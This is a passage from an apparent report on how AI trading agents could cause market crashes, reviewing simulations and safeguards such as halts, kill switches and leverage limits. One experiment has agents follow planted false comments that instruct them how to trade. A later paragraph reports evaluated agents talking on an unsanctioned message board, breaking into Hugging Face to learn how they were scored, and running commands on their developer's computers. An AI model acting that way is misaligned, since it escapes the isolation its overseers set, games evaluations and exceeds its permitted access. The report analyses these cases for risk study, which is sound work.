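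5. The results include the worst outcomes as well as the average, for example the proportion of runs that collapse, or the price fall in the worst twentieth of runs.

Researchers have published few experiments of this kind, and most lack at least two of these features.

### Capable models with false information

The clearest test with a shock is *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), co-written by Andrew Lo, who helped to reconstruct the 2007 crash. The paper simulated 100 rounds of trading in one share. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Each market contained traders who bought and sold at random and agents from one model family. The agents received a noisy estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the agents' purchases minus their sales.

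When the agents had accurate information, they steadied the market, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more strongly against a mispricing. Agents that all push against the same error have a negative loop gain, so their similarity did no harm on average. According to the paper, however, the agents also increased the worst instability.

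The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has jumped to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent should buy, but if it believes the comments, it values the share at $92 to $96 and sells. Every order the agents placed pushed the price toward the true value when there were no false comments, but with them the proportion fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

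This was a correlated failure, and a tester could have found it without a market by showing the comments to each agent separately. Running the market showed how far the shared mistake would push the price. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions hidden in what they read.

The title's claim about better models has less support than the finding about false information. In a separate experiment with seven models, pairs of more capable models traded more alike once the researchers removed the part of each trade that corrected a mispricing. But the market experiment with false comments covered only three models, with three runs per setting. Sonnet, the most capable, made the most mistakes about direction, yet the false comments increased price swings less for Sonnet than for the other two. The researchers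 argue that mixing models from different developers would not have helped, because every agent read the same comments. That is plausible, but they did not run a mixed market.

### Runs on a fund and on a bank

An agent may choose well alone and badly in a group because the right choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, built a test around this problem. Fifty investors each own a share of a fund, and 30 of them, all AI agents, must decide whether to redeem it now for 1 or stay. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

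2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 appears because the fund sells assets at a loss to pay those who leave. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and only 0.79 if all 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both stable outcomes, and this is true whenever θ is between 0.5 and 0.77.

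Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first learned by *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running estimate of the action's reward. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received the rules in a prompt and reasoned about them. When acting alone, an agent of either kind correctly left when θ was below about 0.5 and stayed when it was above.

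In groups of 30, the Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, but the language-model agents split. They were copies of one model with identical prompts and the temperature set to zero, so a population of copies is not always homogeneous. Some expected the others to stay, so they stayed too. Others expected the rest to leave, or considered the worst case, and left. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned the same way and left if their estimate was below a common threshold. At a true value of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left because their estimates differed.

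The Q-learning agents failed badly when the researchers changed the fund's payments so that an investor who stayed received the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payment was the same as before, and the language-model agents behaved much as they had. But each time a Q-learning agent stayed and received nothing, it cut its estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Once that estimate fell below the value of leaving, the agent rarely stayed again and so seldom discovered its mistake. Nearly all the Q-learning agents ended up leaving even when the fund was strong. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the work, contrasts this outcome, in which all the agents lost, with earlier studies in which learning algorithms profited from acting alike by keeping prices high.

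It is unclear how much of that failure depended on the agents being in a group. A single Q-learning agent could also learn to leave too readily after a few bad results from staying, in which case each of the 30 agents would have made the same mistake independently. But each departure also lowers the payment to those who stay, which would make the mistake spread. The single-agent comparison described above used the safer version of the fund, so it does not separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only one language model, which is little evidence about language models in general.

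*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models from six families. In one setting, 15 agents with deposits in the same bank decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. Each agent saw its own position and the bank's public accounts from the previous round, and could not communicate with the others. The bank would have survived if they had left their money in, but it failed in 77% of runs. With four of the seven models, it failed every time. In a second setting, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

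In a third setting, agents had to pledge money to a project that went ahead only if at least 14 of the 15 took part. The project failed in just 23% of runs. Hesitating did not damage anything the agents shared, whereas each withdrawal from the bank left it weaker for the next depositor. The three settings differ in other ways too, but this contrast fits an interactive failure among copies. The percentages do not predict how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was possible. They also ran each model only five times in each setting, so a model that saved the bank every time could still have a true failure rate as high as about 45%.

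### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

*Herding* means ignoring one's own information to follow what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, published by the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment but replaced its 32 finance professionals with four language models, each tested separately. In each market, eight traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing. The share was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the earlier trades, a price that moved with those trades, and a private hint about the share's value that was right 70% of the time.

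In one version, the price responded slowly to trades, so copying the crowd could be profitable. The table shows the proportion of each kind of decision in that version. Most of the remaining decisions followed the hint in only one direction, for example by buying on good news but not selling on bad news.

| | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one | 51% | 97% | 19% |
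| Bought, or sold, whatever the hint | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Refused to trade whatever the hint | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The agents herded less than people partly because they overlooked useful information. In one market, four of the first six traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the share was worth 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one. A trader who also treated the earlier purchases as evidence would have valued the share at 96 after a good hint and 83 after a bad one, and bought either way.

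When Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying would be profitable, their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. Most of the decisions that ignored the hint were herding. A firm that tuned its agents for profit might therefore remove the independence seen in the basic experiment.

These results provide little evidence about correlated failure. The funds of 2007 did not need to copy one another, because their own methods had led them to similar shares. Agents that follow their own information will still act together if they receive the same information or misread it in the same way. Hansen and Lee found an example of shared misreading when they changed the colours that stood for good and bad hints. 99% of decisions followed the hints when green meant good and red meant bad, but only 51% did when the colours were reversed. In 25% of decisions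 with the reversed colours, the agents bought on bad news and sold on good.

The experiment also used models that are now old. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, instead studies real private investors, using 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. If investors trade less alike while ChatGPT is unavailable, the tool was probably making their trades more alike. The paper reports early evidence that this kind of herding adds a new risk to the market. The investors made their own trades, so the study is evidence about shared advice rather than about agents reacting to one another.

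### Copies of one model against a mix

Direct comparisons between copies and a mix of developers' models are rare. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, made one with a forecasting market that other researchers had first run with people. Six agents forecast a share's price over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts also set the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

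The 3 is the dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the share's true value. If everyone forecasts more, the price rises. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

Under the formula, the price's distance from 60 equals the average forecast's distance from 60, divided by 1.05. If every agent forecasts a distance 20% larger than the last one it saw, the loop gain is 1.2/1.05, or 1.14, and a bubble grows. If every agent expects the last price to continue, the loop gain is 1/1.05, or 0.95, and the bubble slowly shrinks.

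Saxena and colleagues first tested 15 models, each in a market made up only of its own copies. Four models formed a bubble in every run, ten never did, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs. They then built a market from six different models. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, and the other four never had. The mixed market formed a bubble in about half of its 50 runs. In 12% of runs, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became unstable only later, so a 25-period test would have missed the instability.

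If the four calm models had kept forecasting 60, the other two would have had to forecast prices more than three times as far from 60 as the last price to make the bubble grow. The calm models must therefore have changed their forecasts. Further runs with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other agent showed how. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend because those forecasts earned less than they could have. GPT-5 Mini switched cautiously, which slowed the bubbles' growth, and it earned 320 points per period, less than the Qwen agents in its markets. Gemini 3 Flash tried to work out how the others were forecasting, which made the bubbles sharper, and it earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents around it.

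The market with mixed models formed fewer bubbles than the one with only copies of Qwen3-14B and more than the one with only copies of GPT-5 Mini, and its outcome was much harder to predict than that of either. This variety appeared in only one mix. Five Qwen agents with a different sixth agent formed a bubble every time.

The table compares the designs of these experiments.

| Experiment | What responds to the agents | Groups | Shock | Runs of each setting |
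|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* | Price | One model family with random traders | Jumps in value; false comments | 3 or 5 |
| Anand and colleagues | Payment to those who stay | Copies | None | 25 for Q-learning, 3 for the language model |
| Fu and colleagues | Money in the bank, company or project | Copies | None | 5 |
| Hansen and Lee | Price | Copies | None | 4 |
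| Saxena and colleagues | Price | Copies and mixes | None | 6 to 20 for copies, 50 for the six-model mix |

None of them exposes a mix of models from different developers to a shock, which is the condition closest to a real crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents follow one another more when a market is under stress.

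### How far the comparison with trading algorithms goes

Writers on AI agents often use the 2010 crash as a warning. Hammond and colleagues cite the study of its account records to support their point that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. The records do show effects compounding, but mostly from ordinary behaviour, such as selling a fixed share of recent volume, rather than from errors. In their list of risk factors, they put correlated failures under "network effects" and feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", which matches the distinction between correlated and interactive failure. They recommend simulations, as well as studies of how well simulations match what agents do once people are using them.

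Chiodo and Müller use the 2010 crash to argue that safe algorithms can do harm when they interact without their developers' knowledge. They add that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 190 among 20. They blame the crash partly on a trader who placed orders he meant to cancel. Later estimates suggest that those orders had almost no effect, but the argument does not depend on the details of the crash. Chiodo and Müller also include Knight Capital's losses of 2012, which came from one firm's faulty software. The booksellers are a better example, because both programs worked as their owners intended.

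AI agents differ from the algorithms of 2010 in three ways that matter for a test. They can communicate directly, whereas the fund company's program learned about other traders only from trading volume. They can infer whom they face, as Gemini 3 Flash tried to do. They can also change their plans during a crisis, so a loop gain measured in the first few rounds may not hold later. This last difference is one of degree, because in 2010 people at trading firms also paused and restarted their systems, and the high-frequency traders changed how they traded once prices began to recover.

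These abilities could make a crash milder or worse. An agent that recognised a temporary shortage of buyers could step in and buy, while one that expected other agents to sell could sell first. Agents may also recognise a test. Saxena and colleagues gave several of the more advanced models the instructions for their market, and the models identified the original experiment or its main result. None could state how high the original bubbles had risen, and the researchers doubt that recognising the experiment explains their findings, but a tester should still check whether agents recognise the test.

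Communication between agents can contribute to group failures, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), said that five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers.

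The agents all came from one developer and were probably near-copies, so their shared motive is unsurprising and resembles a correlated failure. But they also shared their findings and built on each other's work, as in an interactive failure. No trading algorithm in 2007 or 2010 is known to have done anything similar. The number of agents that joined does not show whether their similarity or their interaction mattered more. Seven hundred agents might have attempted the same thing separately, or a few might have started it and the rest followed. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would compare agents that had read the board with agents that had not, and check what each was doing before it first read a message.

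The case also shows a risk in tests meant to study agents one at a time. If the agents have found a way to communicate, their results are no longer independent, and they may agree because they exchanged messages rather than because they are alike. A tester should confirm that the agents are separate before calculating how alike they are.

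## Choosing safeguards for each kind of failure

A safeguard against crashes can reduce the first shock, or weaken or interrupt the reactions that follow. After 2010, regulators focused on the reactions. Their rules suit a crash like the one in May 2010 better than one like August 2007, and some have caused new problems.

### Trading halts and price limits

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading halt for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and the exchanges later extended it to other shares. These halts started only after a bad trade had happened. The first followed mistaken trades in Washington Post shares at about twice the market price. From April 2013, *limit up-limit down* replaced the halts with a rule that blocks such trades. For most large companies, nobody may trade a share more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five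 minutes. If the best quote stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes, so market makers can no longer offer to buy at a penny.

Limit up-limit down had its first serious test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products that day. The S&P 500 was down about 5% soon after the opening, but one large fund that tracks it briefly traded 26% below Friday's close. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the fund and sold the shares it held. But many of those shares had not yet opened or were paused, so they could not work out what the fund was worth or protect themselves. Many pauses came while prices were rising again, which delayed the recovery.

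The price limits prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010. But halting each share separately had broken the link between a fund's price and the prices of the shares it held, an interactive failure among the safeguards. The exchanges later changed how a paused share reopens, so that a large excess of buyers or sellers lengthens the pause. The New York Stock Exchange also stopped accepting stop-loss orders, many of which had again executed at terrible prices.

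A halt can also hasten the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect to be locked in may sell early. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both limits on the first trading day. Three days later it hit both again, ending trading within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities dropped the rule. Many observers blamed the rush to sell before the second limit, only two percentage points beyond the first.

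### Why a halt does not cancel a margin call

A short halt can break a loop in which each trade triggers the next. While trading is stopped, the resellers cannot pass contracts on, and slower investors can place orders. The five-second halt of 2010 seems to have worked this way. It was too short to slow the large seller, whose program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. A halt of a full minute would have cut that volume, and therefore the program's next sale, to zero.

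After a halt of five seconds or fifteen minutes, a fund that has received a margin call still has the same positions and capital, and still owes its lender the same cash. Leverage, the size of their shared positions and market depth set the loop gain for such funds, and a halt can change only depth. If the halt attracts enough buyers to double the depth, a loop gain of 0.8 drops to 0.4, but if it frightens buyers away, the loop gain rises. A fund that owes cash today but cannot sell its halted shares may also sell other assets, which spreads the trouble to another market.

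Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic and many of them needed cash. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and it kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve greatly expanded its support for markets. The halts may still have prevented worse falls within each day. A longer halt can also give a fund time to arrange a loan, although the overnight market closures in August 2007 were evidently too short for that.

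### Limits on orders and speed

The SEC's *market access rule* of November 2010 requires brokers to automatically block obvious mistakes, and orders that would exceed a client's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, before they reach an exchange. It mainly protects against broken software. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's old code ran for about 45 minutes in August 2012. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks and fined it $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

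The SEC's market access rule would do little about either failure. In 2007 each fund sold shares it owned, within its limits. The large seller of 2010 was solvent, its orders were genuine, and it traded futures, which the rule does not cover. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic trading in 2015 but abandoned them in 2020 in favour of three general principles for exchanges.

A limit on the size or speed of a sale acts more directly. The fund company could have set its program to stop selling below a certain price, or to ignore sudden jumps in volume. Ignoring those jumps would have kept the resellers' trades from speeding up the program's sales. But selling more slowly means holding the risk for longer, and a fund facing a margin call may not be able to wait.

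Slowing down all traders is less promising. IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that the fastest traders can't exploit outdated prices. This delay would not have interrupted the loop in the 2010 crash, because the steepest part of the crash lasted 14 seconds, 40,000 times as long as the delay. A much longer delay would also slow market makers, who may offer worse prices if they can't withdraw quotes quickly.

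### Kill switches

A *kill switch* cancels an algorithm's waiting orders and stops it from sending new ones. For an AI agent, it matters whether the switch works independently of the agent. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none could interrupt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research programs that could not send orders by themselves, so anyone who connects one to a broker would have to add such controls. In a survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

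To see the effect of the missing controls, researchers simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded as three real language models had done in tests. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. This is a correlated failure, since the agents had all acted on the same headline. In a second experiment, without a false headline, the researchers started a crash the size of the one in 2010, and 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. That is closer to an interactive failure, because the agents were responding to price falls that other traders had caused.

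The limit up-limit down pause did not begin in any of 300 runs with the headline, probably because the price must stay at the limit for 15 seconds and these crashes ended too quickly. Automatically freezing the agents' orders without calling the language model removed both effects, as did hard loss limits outside the model. The figure of 400 does not apply to a real market, where the dangerous number would depend on how much each agent held and how many other people were ready to buy.

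A safeguard that stops selling can also stop buying. The automatic pauses of May 2010 worked as intended, but they also removed buy orders. A switch that stopped every AI agent in a market would likewise remove the buyers among them, and it might leave some agents with only one side of a balanced position. A loss limit that blocks further orders reduces selling. If it closes the position instead, it is a stop-loss order, and a thousand agents with the same limit could drive prices down together.

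### Testing before release

European Union rules in force since January 2018 require a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it and to keep the tests separate from live trading. The firm must check that the algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will still work in stressed markets. At least once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the past six months. It must also be able to cancel all its orders at once. Exchanges must provide an environment for testing algorithms.

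These tests are well suited to finding malfunctions, and sometimes shared errors. But each firm tests only its own algorithm, so the 2010 selling program would probably have passed, because it did what its operators asked. Testing different firms' algorithms together would be harder to arrange, because rivals have good reason to keep them secret from each other.

A shared set of tests could make agents more alike. If every developer tunes its agents to pass the same simulated crash, many agents may learn the same response, such as to stop buying after a 5% fall. Varying the scenarios and keeping some secret would reduce this risk.

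### Leverage and capital limits

For funds that hold the same positions, leverage is the most effective thing to limit, because halving it cuts the loop gain by three-quarters. A lower limit also reduces each fund's loss from the first shock.

A fund already at its leverage limit has to sell as soon as it loses money, so strictly enforcing the limit in a crisis causes the selling it was supposed to prevent. It helps to keep leverage below the limit. A fund that may go up to 8:1 but normally runs at 6:1 can lose a quarter of its capital before it has to sell anything.

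British authorities applied this idea after the autumn of 2022, when funds that used borrowing to match pension promises had to sell government bonds as prices fell. They told these funds to hold enough reserves to survive a further large fall. When bond prices swung again in the spring of 2026, the market kept working, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes this partly to those reserves. Hedge funds, which had no comparable requirement, amplified the price moves by cutting leverage. For banks, the Bank wants a reserve requirement that regulators can ease when losses arrive in a crisis.

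Capital protects less against a crash like that of 2010. The fast traders sold because they chose to hold few contracts, not because they ran out of money, so a richer trader with the same rule would have sold at the same point.

### The diversity dilemma

If similarity causes correlated failure, the obvious remedy is diversity across firms, which can fall even as each firm diversifies its own holdings. Wolf Wagner's *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) explains that each bank becomes safer by spreading its money more widely, but if all banks do this, they end up owning the same assets.

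To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two strategies each lose between 0% and 100% of the money invested in them, with every amount equally likely and each loss independent of the other. A fund fails if it loses more than 80% of its money.

| How two funds divide their money | Chance that a given fund fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a different strategy | 20% | 4% |
| Each with three-quarters in a different strategy and a quarter in the other | 10.7% | 5.3% |
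| Both half in each strategy | 8% | 8% |

Full diversification makes each fund much safer but doubles the chance that both fail together. If losing both funds is more than eight times as harmful as losing one, society is better off when each keeps to its own strategy. The middle row is better than either extreme over a wide range. Nicholas Beale and colleagues, in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), likewise suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Regulators would then treat a bank's similarity to its rivals as a risk, even if its own portfolio looks safe.

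The same thing can happen with AI models. A firm that averages the advice of five leading models protects itself against one model's mistakes. But if every firm averages the same five, they will all act on the same advice.

Giving different firms different models avoids correlated failures, which a tester can find by questioning one agent, but it may introduce failures that arise from interaction and appear only in some combinations of models. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, for example, normally calm models joined in bubbles when mixed with others. That experiment covered only one mixture, so it is a reason to test mixtures but hardly a reason to give every firm the same model.

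### Varying the selling rules instead of the models

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared several of these remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage private investors' savings. The agents held 5% of a market of 20 stocks. Their opinions about stocks came from a few model providers, one of which served 80% of clients. Half of the agents automatically cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% of them halved theirs after a 15% loss. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down by about 1.4%. The table shows how each remedy changed that figure.

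| Remedy | Change in the market-wide fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice for each client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random differences added to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the agents' total trading after a surge | −35% (±4) |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | −52% (±6) |
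| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Changing the number of model providers made no difference because agents' opinions mostly led them to move money from one share to another. The market fell when agents cut all their holdings at once in response to volatility and losses, which every agent could see whichever model it used. The best remedy depended on the rule for selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, using different settings reduced the fall by 65% and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Combining the two remedies had no measurable cost for clients.

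Diversity of providers helped when a single provider failed. False information fed to a provider with 80% of the agents caused a fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider had 10% of them. If the false information reached every provider, the fall was about the same with ten providers as with a few.

Similarity between models can still be harmful. Kohli's main measure tracks the market as a whole, which barely moved on the two days in August 2007 when similar funds lost heavily. Another measure in the simulation is closer to that event because it tracks how far the agents push individual shares apart. Kohli recommends diverse models to reduce this effect, but ten equal providers reduced it by only 5%, give or take 3, even among agents with strong opinions. The three changes to the selling rules reduced it by 24%.

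The advice to vary the selling rules also depends on weak feedback between selling and falling prices. In a test with a harsher price response and automatic selling by every agent, Kohli estimated a loop gain of only 0.06. Where each round of selling moves prices much more, staggered rules could cause a chain reaction in which each agent's sales trigger the next agent's. Kohli's agents followed fixed formulas rather than using language models, and nobody yet has data on real agents' trades at this scale.

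### Reporting crowded positions

Funds in 2007 could not see one another's positions. Large US hedge-fund managers have since had to report their funds' positions and borrowing confidentially to the SEC. Since December 2023, they have also had to report very large losses or margin increases within 72 hours. A 72-hour deadline is slow for a crisis that lasts a week, but the regular reports can reveal crowding beforehand. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 showed the danger of each bank seeing only its own part of a client's positions. Archegos had built huge bets on a few shares through several banks, which lost more than $10 billion.

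Publishing individual funds' positions could make a crash worse. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed that traders who learn a rival must sell can profit by selling first and buying back later, which deepens the fall in prices. Confidential reports to a regulator, or published totals that conceal individual funds, are safer.

For an interactive failure, records of orders are more useful than records of holdings. Since 2020, US brokers have reported orders in shares and options, including cancelled ones, to a central database. The database does not cover futures, so regulators could not use it to trace a crash from the E-mini into the stock market.

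Kohli proposes a way to measure AI agents' combined trading without exposing any client. Each platform adds up its clients' trades, and a regulator sees only the total for all platforms, with a little random noise added. In 240 simulated markets, an index built from total trading, volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The noise made no difference to a trading cap based on the total when there were ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on an extra 23 days in every 100. The index uses the same kind of price response as the simulated markets, so it would probably do less well in a real market.

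### What the authorities propose

The Bank of England has gone further than most regulators in treating AI agents as a population. In April 2025 its *Financial Stability in Focus* presented firm-level controls and supervision as ways to manage AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions. By June 2026 its deputy governor was asking, in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), whether the system as a whole could "observe and contain" what firms' models do. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the BIS on experimental simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden had told Parliament in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

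Breeden suggested that the simulations could help decide whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce a policy. Another possibility was to build public goals into the agents' own objectives. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch, as reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). A switch for faulty models, as Breeden described it, would not obviously apply to an interactive failure, in which every model works as designed.

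In July the Bank of England reported that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. The Bank's simulation, Project Logos, uses language-model agents as portfolio managers in an artificial market. In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents might also collude or threaten the supply of liquidity.

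In its assessment that month, the committee accepted that agents could cause such pressures even while each pursued its intended goal, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents. In an October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy.

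*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Financial Stability Board, 2026), a consultation document of 10 June, proposes 12 practices, all at the level of the firm, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls the practices a menu from which firms could choose, and argues that responsible adoption reduces risks to the financial system. That argument is surely right for malfunctions. It is less convincing for the failures of 2007 and 2010, when many of the firms involved were following sensible rules of their own.

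The table compares the safeguards by the kind of failure they address.

| Safeguard | Correlated failure | Interactive failure | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts and price limits | Weak: positions and debts remain | Strong against fast loops | Early selling; broken links between markets |
| Limits on orders and speed | Moderate: spreads out sales, if lenders allow it | Strong if they cut the link that feeds the loop | Sellers bear risk for longer; market makers offer worse prices |
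| Kill switches | Strong if they freeze a shared mistake before the orders go out | Mixed: they stop buyers as well as sellers | Liquidity disappears; balanced positions lose one half |
| Testing one agent at a time | Moderate: finds a shared error if the test includes its trigger | Weak | Agents tuned to the same test become more alike |
| Testing agents together | Strong: shows how far a shared error moves prices | Strong, for the combinations tested | False confidence about untested combinations |
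| Leverage and capital limits | Strong if funds keep room below the limit | Weak where the loop runs without borrowing | Forced sales when losses push funds over the limit |
| Reporting of positions and orders | Moderate: reveals crowding in advance | Moderate: order records help to trace the loop afterwards | Rivals exploit published positions |
| Different models | Moderate: contains one model's errors, but not errors all models share | Uncertain; may add new reactions | Mixtures can fail unpredictably |
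| Different selling rules | Strong in simulation when the loop is weak | Uncertain | Staggered sales may trigger one another |
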